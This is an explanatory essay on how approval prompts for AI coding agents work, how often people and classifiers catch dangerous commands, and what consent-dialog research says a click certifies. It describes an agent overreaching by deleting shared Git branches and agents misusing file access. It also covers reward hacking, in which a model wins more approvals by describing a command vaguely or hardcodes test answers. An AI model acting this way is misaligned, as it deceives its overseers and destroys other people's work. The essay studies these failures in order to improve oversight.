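# How Approval Interfaces Shape What AI Agents Learn Is Acceptable

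## How an agent asks for approval and where the answer goes

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Its reply can be an instruction to run a command, edit a file or send a message, which the program around the model carries out. Some of these actions do damage that can't be undone, so many agents pause before acting and show an approval prompt, a message that describes the proposed action and asks a person to allow or refuse it. The person usually answers with one click or keypress. An approval is the system's record that the person chose to allow the action, regardless of what they read or thought.

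In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. The user's approval click lets the action run, but it can also become a lasting permission or data for training the next version of the model. How far the click can be relied on for these purposes depends on how well it shows that the action was acceptable, meaning that the user asked for it or would have agreed to it with a clear view of its effects.

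### One deletion, from request to execution

Programmers keep the versions of their code in a system such as Git, which lets each of them develop changes on a separate branch. A branch can sit on one programmer's own computer, on a server that the whole team shares, or on both. Anthropic, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a case adapted from its log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match their names, and issued a command to delete the matches. An invented command that follows those steps looks like this:

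`git branch -r | grep 2025 | sed 's|origin/||' | xargs git push origin --delete`

It lists the server's branches and deletes those with "2025" in the name. These include `report-2025`, which nobody has touched for a year, and `tax-2025`, where a colleague still has unfinished work.

Anthropic says such a command should be stopped because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The command is an example of overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for, even if it looks helpful. Anthropic distinguishes an agent that understands the user's goal but goes too far from one that misjudges what an action will affect, for example by mistaking a shared branch for its own. Overreach and error are hard to tell apart here because either could produce the same delete command.

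The model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces the command as text, and Claude Code, the program around it, determines what happens next. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a general form of this arrangement, in which a gate first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and a person decides on whatever remains. Designers sort the actions by whether someone can reverse them and how much harm a wrong one would do. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also applies "ask" rules, after the deny rules and before the allow rules. The program enforces all of these rules, so the user's instructions can change what the model attempts but not what the rules let through.

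Suppose no rule covers the delete command and the session is in Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most edits, commands and network access. The prompt shows a short description, the command itself, and a question about whether to proceed. The user can choose Yes, Yes without being asked again about commands of a stated form, or No. Some prompts also have an option to hand later decisions to an automatic reviewer. If the user picks Yes, Claude Code runs the command, the server deletes the branches, and the output goes back to the model, which continues its work. If the user picks No without adding a comment, the agent's turn ends.

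The user can also type a comment with a Yes or No. The model receives a comment on No as the reason for the refusal, and the agent continues working with that information. It receives a comment on Yes only after the command has run. Users can't add comments to the answers that apply most widely, which are those that save a rule or cover the rest of the session.

By late 2026 many users no longer see this prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, where a second model, instead of the user, reviews actions. One reason was that users approved 97% of per-action prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic has since made auto mode the usual starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Wang and colleagues' observation in the spring that no deployed system trusted a model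 alone to judge safety is already out of date. Users still answer prompts when they choose Manual mode, when they write an "ask" rule, when the agent presents a plan, and when the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### Three uses of one click

At its narrowest, a Yes to the branch deletion permits that command once. It can leave very little record. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the log entry for such a decision in Codex, the company's coding agent, shows only whether the answer was "approved" or "denied" and whether it came from the user or a configuration setting.

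A click can also create a standing permission, a rule or inference that lets later actions run without a new prompt. In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule for future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. A rule covering `git push *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, would allow deletions as well as ordinary uploads. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

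The click can also become training data. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows interaction data from individual plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, to be used for model training from 24 April 2026 unless the user opts out. The data includes "outputs accepted or modified by you" and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but Business and Enterprise customers are excluded. GitHub does not explain how it uses acceptances in training. A developer could train a model to imitate accepted code, use acceptances to filter examples, or turn each one into a score.

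A product may use an approval click to permit one action, create a standing permission, or supply training data, and one use does not imply the others. For example, two developers can answer the same Claude Code prompt with a plain Yes. Both clicks permit the action, and neither creates a standing permission. Anthropic does not train on the first developer's session by default because it is on a Team plan, but it can train on the second's, which is on a Pro plan with the model-improvement setting on. If both had chosen "don't ask again", both would have a standing permission, but the training rules would be the same. However, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, pressing thumbs up or down lets the company train on a commercial customer's chats and coding sessions.

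An approval can also serve as a training signal without granting lasting permission. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a training system for a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Pressing Tab inserts the suggestion, and the tool reports `accepted=True` as the training signal. If ten seconds pass without a Tab, or the programmer makes other edits, it reports `accepted=False`. If a programmer reads for eleven seconds and then accepts, the tool has already reported a refusal.

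The uses also differ in how far they extend the user's answer beyond the command in the prompt. When the click permits only that command, the program can run it without inferring why the user approved, though whether the user can approve on behalf of the colleague with work on `tax-2025` is a separate question. A standing permission applies the answer to commands the user hasn't seen. Training extends it further, to the sessions of people who never saw the prompt.

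### Six choices in the design of a prompt

A designer decides what users will be asked to approve. Wang and colleagues divide the design of approval prompts into six choices.

| Choice | What the designer settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the person approves | Devin, a coding agent, presents a plan and later a finished set of code changes |
| Granularity | How much one answer covers | Manus, a general-purpose agent, asks about each terminal command |
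| Trigger | What makes the agent stop | Codex stops when an action would leave its sandbox, a walled-off area with limited access to files and the network |
| Answers | What the person can reply | LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, offers approve, edit and reject |
| Information | What the prompt shows | ChatGPT Actions, which calls outside services, asks for permission with almost no context |
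| Repetition | How the design cuts the number of prompts | Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking, which by Anthropic's count removes 84% of prompts |

Each choice changes what a Yes to the branch deletion would mean. Under per-action approval, the user judges the delete command by itself. Under plan approval, the user answers once for the whole plan, which might include a line such as "remove stale branches from the shared server". The word "server" might be enough to stop someone who meant to delete only the local copies. But neither the plan nor the command names `tax-2025`, since the command contains only a pattern and not the branch names it matches. A prompt that listed each branch with its author and last-change date would make the problem easy to see.

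The rules for when an agent asks for approval affect how many other prompts compete for the user's attention. With its usual settings, Codex reads and edits files and runs commands in the working folder without asking, but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Deleting branches on a server requires the network, so Codex would ask, probably with few other prompts around it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the same request could appear among prompts to approve edits and tests.

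The answers a prompt offers also matter. If it offers only allow and deny, a user who wants every deletion but one must accept or refuse them all. An edit option lets the user remove `tax-2025` from the deletion list, and that correction carries far more information than allow or deny.

These choices tend to occur together, and the most common combination is a poor one. Wang and colleagues found the most informative displays, such as a line-by-line comparison of old and new code, on file edits and plan reviews, while most prompts show a raw command on a single line. Every method they found in production for reducing repetition either expands what the agent may do without asking or relies on someone having configured a sandbox correctly. They worked from public documentation, and some of these products have changed since, so the counts will change. Claude Code still shows the raw command on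 one line in Manual mode.

### How a model learns from feedback

A language model computes its output from billions of adjustable numbers, which training changes. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The rules of a board game determine the reward, but no such rules exist for helpful answers, so developers ask people to judge them.

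The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out its usual sequence. It begins with comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater, a person paid to judge model outputs, picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, such that differences in score predict the raters' picks. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

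P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. If A leads by one point, raters can be expected to prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty if its behavior changes too much.

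Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, stress that preferences and rewards are different kinds of thing, although reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a model of preferences as the reward. A rater's pick ranks one answer above another, and the reward model converts many such picks into a single scale. An approval differs from both, because the user with the branches is asked whether to permit an action, not how good it is or how it compares with alternatives.

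Instead of using raters, developers can learn from implicit feedback, which is behaviour, such as clicking or keeping an edit, that they treat as evidence of what a person wants. RLinf uses the Tab key this way, without a reward model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the code editor company Cursor, describes turning users' responses into rewards for a coding agent.

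All of these rewards are proxies for something the developers cannot measure directly, and training optimizes the proxy. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives some examples. An agent in a racing game spins in circles to collect points and never finishes the race. Language models pass software tests by writing in the expected answers instead of code that solves the general problem. Many researchers see such cases as instances of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

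This can happen even with a measure that starts out decent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this partly to compression. People want many things from an output, and combining them into a single reward signal loses some of what matters. The loss may be barely noticeable in ordinary outputs, but strong optimisation searches a huge range of outputs and settles on whatever scores highest, including outputs that score higher than they deserve. Familiar results include long-windedness and sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

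Suppose an agent describes its command as "delete 40 branches from the shared server, 3 with changes from this week", and users approve it 60% of the time. When it describes the same command as "tidy up stale branches", they approve it 95% of the time. If the reward is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, training makes the vaguer description more common and raises the approval rate, though the deletion is identical. The approval rate would also rise if training worked as the developers hope and produced an agent that checks for recent work and leaves those branches alone.

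### Four users behind one Yes

Wang and colleagues argue that a person who approves an action expresses intent directly, which makes the answer more reliable than a model's guess at what the person meant. The argument is strong for rules that users write themselves, such as permission to read the files in one folder, but weaker for a click on a command that the agent wrote. A user who clicked Yes to the branch deletion may have read the pattern, known about `tax-2025` and wanted it gone. The user may equally have thought the command affected only local copies, wanted most of the branches gone but had no way to keep one, or clicked without reading. A log like the one Codex keeps records all four cases as approved by the user.

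## How people answer repeated approval prompts

A product's approval rate doesn't show how common each of these four types of user is. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its March report. The company suspects that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably safe and routine. When most requests are harmless, the approval rate is a very poor measure of how carefully users review them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of which are dangerous. A reviewer who judges every request correctly approves 99.5% of them. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random without reading any approves 97%, and has about a one in seven chance of stopping at least one of the dangerous requests.

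The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a better model may propose fewer actions worth refusing.

Anthropic takes the 39% rejection rate for plans as a sign that users examine them more closely, which is probably partly right. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one, and a user may reject a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach. Plans are also written in prose, so users can judge them without knowing how to read shell commands. Neither percentage measures the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous or unauthorised actions that the reviewer refuses. Measuring that requires knowing which actions were dangerous or unauthorised.

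### One dangerous prompt per tester

To study how people answer a dangerous approval prompt, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so answering Yes never ran anything harmful.

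The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewing model, a classifier, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
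| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers mostly failed to catch the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers' catch rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so these figures compare different people and don't track anyone's decline. People who click quickly may get through more prompts and so make up more of the late group. It would be surprising if that explained a drop of more than two-thirds, but the published figures don't rule it out.

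Anthropic doesn't report how often testers made the opposite error of refusing harmless commands. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. In March, Anthropic found that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions.

### Reviewing a project that belongs to someone else

None of Anthropic's testers was working on their own project, which probably made them less likely to catch the dangerous command. A command that wipes a folder does little damage in an environment that exists only for a study, and a paid tester has a reason to keep the task moving. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said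 they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Some of the testers may have approved the dangerous command because they correctly judged that nothing they cared about was at risk.

Other features of the study should have made the task easier than real use. People usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. The branch deletion from the last section is much subtler. It is dangerous because a colleague has unfinished work on `tax-2025`, which the project's owner might know about but a hired tester could not. The 13.6% figure therefore applies to strangers facing blatant commands. Owners probably do better on these, although ownership would have to matter enormously to close a gap of 75 percentage points. The study didn't test how well owners catch an ordinary-looking command that goes beyond the request.

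The classifier also does worse on those cases. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 cases of overreach from real sessions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

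Anthropic has published some evidence from real projects. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It had a model grade each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode included a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Using real projects answers the objection about other people's code, but users chose their own mode. Developers who work on production systems may prefer to approve actions by hand, and their mistakes would be more serious in either mode. The percentages also don't give the risk of a typical session, because they apply only to flagged ones.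 Anthropic published these results in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Rare dangers and repeated messages

Even the testers who met the dangerous command early missed it about 83% of the time, which fatigue within the session can't explain. Part of the reason may be that dangerous commands are rare. People searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the target appeared in 1% of displays instead of 50%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

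Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They spread these over nine months to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The setting changed along with the share of cancers, so the setting may account for some of the difference. However, Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

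Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates two possible reasons for the extra misses. One is that people become worse at telling targets from non-targets, which lowers their sensitivity, d′. The other is that they demand more evidence before they report a target, which raises their criterion, c. Let H be the share of targets that a person reports and F the share of non-targets that they report by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve:

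d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in the criterion, about 1.8 standard deviations, but no reliable change in sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. In the mammogram study, however, both measures changed. False alarms were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, and with those figures the formulas give a criterion that rises from −0.28 to 0.16 and a sensitivity that falls from 1.79 to 1.37. This calculation is rough because it treats 14 radiologists as one observer, but it suggests that attention may also have declined.

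Demanding more evidence when danger is rare is often sensible. Suppose a share p of requests is dangerous. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of errors down should refuse a request when the evidence favours danger over safety by a ratio greater than

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a wrong approval)

If half the requests are dangerous and both errors do equal harm, this threshold is 1. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, it rises to 999, and the user should approve nearly everything. But the two errors rarely do equal harm. Refusing a safe request might waste ten seconds, while approving a dangerous one might destroy eight hours of a colleague's work, which is 2,880 times as long. With those losses and the same 1-in-1,000 rate, the threshold is about 0.35, so the user should refuse, or at least stop and check, even when the command looks somewhat more likely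 to be safe than not. However, the larger loss falls on the colleague rather than on the user who makes the decision.

Habituation is the decline in attention to a message that someone sees repeatedly. It depends on the number of exposures, whereas the prevalence effect depends on how often the target appears. A person who expects danger to be rare can miss it even in the first prompt of a session. An experimenter could separate the two effects by varying the number of prompts while holding the share of dangerous ones fixed, and then doing the reverse. In ordinary use they occur together, because 50 harmless prompts both repeat the same message and lead the user to expect that danger is rare. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study could come from either effect, and the testers may also have brought habits from earlier work with agents.

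Lapses of attention may cause some of the prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the 1,420 displays, they asked participants whether their thoughts had been on the task. People missed the rare target more often, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The researchers still think it likely that rarity has some direct effect. That effect may have been harder to see in this experiment because participants never learned whether an answer was right. Caruso and colleagues found smaller criterion shifts without such feedback than with feedback after every answer. Approval prompts give users partial feedback, since nobody tells them that a Yes was correct, but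 a command that runs with no visible damage looks a lot like confirmation.

A browser game gives a rough idea of how well people spot threats when threats are common. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and about 34% of the commands are threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports the results of more than 40,000 runs. The average player missed a third of the threats, compared with 86% for Anthropic's testers. The miss rate for the most obviously destructive commands was 11.7%, and only 7% of players approved everything. The two groups differed in more than how often they saw threats, since the players also knew they were looking for threats and had chosen to play. Players also refused many harmless commands. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe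 commands.

Making threats common overall might not be enough, because the rarity of each kind matters too. In a game that imitates airport baggage screening, players spotted an item 92% of the time if it appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of the time if it appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A developer who has learned to stop at `rm -rf`, which deletes folders without asking for confirmation, may still approve a `git push` that deletes something, because that form of deletion is unfamiliar.

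Some misses may be due to haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that observers speed up when targets are rare and catch many of their errors if they can correct their last answer. A user who approves a command usually can't correct that answer, because the agent runs the command immediately.

### When there is no decision to make

All of these experiments involve someone who sees a prompt and could recognise the danger in it. In many real incidents, the user sees no prompt or couldn't recognise the danger from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, and excludes cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Harm had occurred in 158 of the reports, and the rest describe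 demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers traced the causes to the model, the program around it and the user's review, often in combination. User review contributed to the problem in 105 reports.

In 80 of the 105 cases, the users approved everything automatically, for example by turning on a "YOLO mode" setting that lets every action run without a prompt. These users decided once, before the agent had proposed anything. Zhong and colleagues blame the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session, and say the users accepted the risk. They inferred these motives from public complaints, and some users may have thought the risk was small.

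In 31 reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` runs whatever the file contains, but the prompt doesn't show the contents, so reading it more carefully would not help. In another case, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the prompt showed a long chain of shell commands to check for the file, edit it and search the result. Poor information probably explains few of the misses in Anthropic's study, where the commands were clearly dangerous as written.

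The two counts add up to more than 105 because some reports involve both problems. They don't show how common each problem is among users, because people usually post when something goes badly wrong, not when they read a prompt and refuse it. Most of the sources are GitHub issues, whose authors tend to be technical users with time to write one.

### What practitioners say makes them approve

Users' stated rules are fairly strict, so the problem isn't only that they don't care. These are some of the answers that 107 practitioners gave to Salerno and colleagues.

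| Kind of request or situation | How it affects approval | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely | 98% |
| Isolated environment | More likely | 82% |
| Clearly limited scope | More likely | 81% |
| Trust in the tool or its vendor | More likely | 57% |
| Deleting files | Less likely | 69% |
| Request doesn't fit the task | Less likely | 67% |
| Access to sensitive data | Never | 62% |
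| Full administrator rights | Never | 56% |
| Deletion | Never | 23% |

Respondents reported less care when describing how they handle actual prompts. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. Respondents could choose several answers, and many look at one part of the request, such as the named file (32%) or the command or title (25%). They are more careful with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77%) and with requests they didn't expect (64%). Focusing limited attention on these requests is sensible, but it only works if people recognize them. Someone who reads only the title "Clean up old branches" may not realize that the command deletes anything on a server.

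In a separate question, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, even allowing for different people and stakes. Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports from volunteers found through professional contacts and online communities, so the figures for careful reading are probably too high.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code still often approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approve at least one of seven types of agent action this way. The share was 61% among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A deletion on a shared server leaves no trace in the code,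 so a developer can check every line the agent wrote and still miss it. However, developers who inspect line-by-line changes to code were less likely to skip close review when approving access to secrets or sensitive data, changes to production settings, and destructive commands.

Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who approve freely run into more incidents. The survey can't show whether knowing about problems affects how people review actions or the reverse, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would make users read the prompts.

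Some users who don't read prompts watch the agent instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites usage data from Anthropic in which experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works. Watching the agent can be a good way to supervise edits, which are easy to reverse, but it is little use against the branch deletion, which takes a second or two.

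The interviews also suggest why the same person is more careful on some days than others. One practitioner worried about permissions at first and "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approves without much thought when rushing to finish something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, and that a system shouldn't treat them as proof that the user wants the same answer next time. They didn't measure how many approvals come from each cause, and some of the decline in care is better justified. In the survey, 34% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 32% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. A deadline, however, is no evidence that an agent is reliable. An interviewee with three hours left to deliver described reading nothing, testing the result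 and shipping it if it worked, but might have refused some of those requests with more time.

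## What consent-dialog research says a click certifies

Long before AI agents existed, people were accepting licence agreements, granting permissions to phone apps, dismissing browser warnings and agreeing to cookies. Researchers could often watch people answer these prompts and then test what they had noticed or understood. Their results help separate six claims that people tend to read into a single approval.

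| What a Yes might certify | Evidence that would support it | How a Yes to the branch deletion could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| The user saw the prompt | Eye tracking, or an accurate description afterwards | The user presses Enter while reading something else |
| The user understood it | The user can say what the command will do | The user thinks it deletes only local copies |
| The user weighed it | Answers change when the risk changes | The user knows it affects the server but answers as they did the last 40 times |
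| The user had a workable alternative | Refusing or editing is easy, and some people do it | The user wants to keep one branch, but can only accept or refuse the whole command |
| The user authorised this exact action | The prompt identifies everything the command will affect, and the program runs that and nothing else | The prompt shows a pattern and never the name `tax-2025` |
| The user would endorse the result | The user sees the effects and would choose the same again | The user hears about the colleague's lost work and wishes they had refused |

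Most of these claims can be true or false independently of each other. For example, how carefully a user reads before clicking doesn't determine whether they will be happy with the result.

### Answering without reading

Böhme and Köpsell (2010, *Trained to accept?*) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to agree when the wording was polite or the button labels presented the decision as voluntary, although earlier work in social psychology had suggested the opposite. They think licence agreements, which usually have to be accepted before the software will run, had trained people to agree. The more a dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. They used how quickly people answered and whether they opened the online help to distinguish blind answers from considered ones. Speed is an imperfect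 sign, since someone already familiar with a dialog can also answer quickly. But users of a privacy tool should be more careful than most people about what they agree to, which makes the result more striking.

People can also miss new content in a familiar dialog. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), describes an experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% noticed at once. Anthropic's testers faced much the same task with the planted command. Attention can start to drop very early. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports a large fall in activity in the brain's visual areas the second time people saw a warning.

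Some people don't know that there is anything to read. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied the list of permissions that Android phones then showed on the last page before installation. In the laboratory, they asked 24 people to install a coupon app on their own phones and talk through what they were doing. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. The sample was small, but in a separate online survey of 308 Android users, a similar share (17.5%) said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

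### Reading without understanding

Felt and colleagues also asked the survey respondents three multiple-choice questions about what certain permissions allow. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Only eight of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right, and the average score was 21%, though about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. People who said they had looked at permissions scored 30%, compared with 19% for the rest.

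Many of the mistakes seem to come from the headings. Android listed the permission to make phone calls in small type under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Of the people asked about this permission, 35% correctly said that it let the app place calls, and 32% wrongly said that it let the app charge their credit card. An agent's approval prompt can mislead a careful reader in the same way if its short description of the command is vague.

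Refusals don't prove understanding either. Five of the 25 people in the laboratory study could describe in detail a time they had rejected an app because of its permissions. When Felt and colleagues asked these five to explain the permissions of an app they used, one explained none correctly and another explained two out of seven. People can also heed browser warnings without understanding them. According to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*, when researchers at Google and the University of Pennsylvania used graphics to steer people towards the safe option, many more followed the advice, but comprehension stayed low for every text the researchers tested. A developer who trains an agent on refusals should therefore be as wary of them as of approvals.

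*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about approval prompts for agents. In the study, 80 volunteers were asked to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, answered 57% of the comprehension questions correctly.

### Knowing the risk and accepting it anyway

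Vance and colleagues designed a field experiment in which participants could hardly accept a risky app permission out of ignorance. They built an app store, told student participants that it had nothing to do with the research team, and asked them to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. The instructions named four permissions that participants must never accept: charging purchases to their credit card, deleting their photos, recording audio at any time and selling their browsing data. Participants had to pass a quiz on these before they started, and could lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that asked for them. Afterwards they rated their concern about these permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones.

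Of the 102 students in the analysis, 55 always saw a warning with the same design, and 47 saw one whose appearance changed, for example with a new colour or an animation. Both groups began by refusing 87% of the risky apps. By the end of the three weeks, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% with the fixed design and 76% with the changing one. Participants saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, far fewer than many users of agents see.

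The experiment also helps separate the effect of repetition from the effect of danger being rare, which Anthropic's study of testers could not do. Of the experiment's 7,248 warnings, 2,695 (37%) included a forbidden permission, so the decline is hard to attribute to rarity.

Participants may also have become less strict for fairly reasonable causes other than habituation. They may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, or that nobody was taking away their credit. Refusing also meant finding another app. But these reasons apply equally to both groups, so they don't explain why changing the look of the warning made a difference of 21 percentage points. Inattention probably accounts for a good part of the fall with the fixed design.

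A second experiment by Vance and colleagues supports that reading. They scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes for half an hour on each of five consecutive days, while warnings and other software images appeared for three seconds each. New images each day let them distinguish habituation from general tiredness. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points in an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. In the field experiment too, people were more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings.

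### Some warnings work

The best evidence that people don't ignore everything that appears on their screens comes from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which recorded responses to 25.4 million real warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often people ignored each type of warning and continued to the website.

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
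| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. In earlier laboratory studies, far fewer people had heeded warnings, partly because those studies tested older designs. In one of them, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Some of Anthropic's testers may have had the same reasons.

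The rates also depend on how often the warnings are right. Warnings about harmful software and fake sites were almost never false alarms, so nearly everyone should have heeded them. Identity warnings often appear because someone has set up a legitimate site badly, so ignoring one may be a good decision.

Firefox's design may explain some of the gap between its 33% and Chrome's 70%, but the browsers also differed in which warnings they counted. Chrome didn't let users bypass identity warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox also remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning, Firefox records one acceptance in two warnings (50%), while Chrome records nine in ten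 (90%). An agent's approval rate can shift in the same way. If users save rules for routine safe commands, those commands stop producing prompts and the approval rate falls, even if nobody has become more careful.

Whether people respond to a warning's content is better evidence of attention. Chrome's identity warning gave the specific reason for the problem, and people ignored it 82% of the time when the browser didn't trust the organisation that had issued the site's certificate, but 57% of the time when the certificate had expired. Firefox put the reason in a later dialog, where it made little difference. In that dialog, 21% of users unticked a box that would have made Firefox remember the exception permanently. They wanted to visit the site without giving it lasting permission, a choice that someone clicking without thinking wouldn't make.

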